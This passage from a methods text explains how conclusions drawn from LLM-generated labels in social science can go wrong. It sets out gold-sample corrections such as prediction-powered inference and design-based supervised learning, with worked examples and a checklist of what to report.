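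Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often conclusions based on LLM labels differ from those based on human labels. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About 31% of the conclusions differed with the best models, and about half with the smallest. Most of the errors were failures to detect a real effect. Good labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. The models are now dated, and newer ones would probably do better.

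The study also shows how easily a researcher can find a desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Revision passes add more choices, including which neighbours to use, the update order and the stopping rule. An analyst who tries several settings and keeps the most interesting outcome could easily report an artefact.

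### Correcting an estimate with gold labels

A gold sample can correct a summary figure even though most individual labels stay uncorrected. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the model's average over all N items and subtracting its average error on n gold-labelled ones:

θ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ ( f(xⱼ) − yⱼ )

Here f is the model's label and y is the gold label, each 1 for "checking" and 0 otherwise. The 95% interval is θ ± 1.96 √( σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N ), where σ²₁ is the variance of the errors f − y and σ²₂ is the variance of the model's labels.

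For example, an LLM might label 12% of 10,000 sentences from model B as "checking". If a random sample of 400 sentences with gold labels shows that the LLM missed 32 checking sentences and wrongly applied the label to none, its average error is −8 percentage points. The corrected share is then 20%, with an interval of ±2.7 percentage points. The 400 gold labels alone would give ±3.9 points, and matching the narrower interval without the LLM's labels would take about 820 gold labels.

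The correction also works for revised labels, provided they are final before the analyst draws the sample. The sample must exclude items whose gold labels were used as anchors or to choose the settings, because the errors on those items will be unusually small. The interval will also be too narrow unless the calculation accounts for which sentences come from the same trace.

If the model's labels are poor, the interval can be wider than with gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ = 0 uses only the gold labels, and λ = 1 gives the original formula.

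Design-based supervised learning suits an audit that deliberately samples more flips. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it after showing the danger of uncorrected labels. In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The method replaces each label with

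ỹ = g + (R/π)(y − g)

where g is a prediction of the gold label from the model's label and other information, R is 1 if the item has a gold label and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which the analyst sampled it. An unaudited item simply gets g. For an audited flip with π = 0.2, g = 0.3 and a gold label of 1, the value is 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8. No single item can be 3.8 of a checking sentence, but the averages come out right, and the analyst can use these values in a regression.

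The method requires every item to have a known, non-zero chance of selection, a condition given by Egami and colleagues. Auditing only the flips would break this condition, because unchanged labels could never be selected. Very small probabilities are allowed but make the results noisy. In the invented audit, each sampled unchanged sentence represents 45 sentences in the run, including itself.

Evidence on how much these corrections help is mixed. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning usually used gold labels more efficiently than prediction-powered inference, but was sometimes unstable for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. In *LUCID*, design-based supervised learning with 200 gold labels made regression coefficients 7.2 times more accurate than gold labels alone. The test favoured the method because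 200 steps contain only about 17 unsound ones, too few to estimate ten coefficients well from gold labels alone. The advantage disappeared above about 1,000 gold labels.

Baumann and colleagues, however, found that the corrections reduced false positives but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than simply mixing human and model labels did. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, and using 1,000 led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average of any approach. It therefore makes sense to report the estimate from human labels alone beside the corrected one.

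*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the size of the gold sample and warns that treating the model's labels as gold leads to samples that are too small. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes replacing gold labels with several imperfect measurements of each item. Such methods generally need the measurements' errors to be unrelated, so labels from successive revision passes would be a poor choice.

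### What to report

Fang and colleagues recommend logging every prompt and answer with the model version, settings and time, because providers can change a hosted model without notice. Baumann and colleagues add that researchers should register their settings in advance and report every model and prompt they tried. For revision passes, a reader also needs:

- the label definitions, the full revision prompt and the rule for choosing neighbours
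- the update order, the stopping rule, the cap, and whether the run reached a fixed point
- the number of flips in each pass, by old and new label
- the labels from the first pass and every later one
- how the analyst drew the gold sample, with the selection probabilities, and how well the annotators agreed before any discussion
- the number of audited flips that went from wrong to right, right to wrong and wrong to wrong, in total and for each class
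- accuracy, precision and recall before and after revision, with intervals that allow for grouping
- the result of at least one alternative on the same gold sample, such as voting or joint labelling
- the study's main finding under the first-pass labels, the final labels and the gold-corrected estimate
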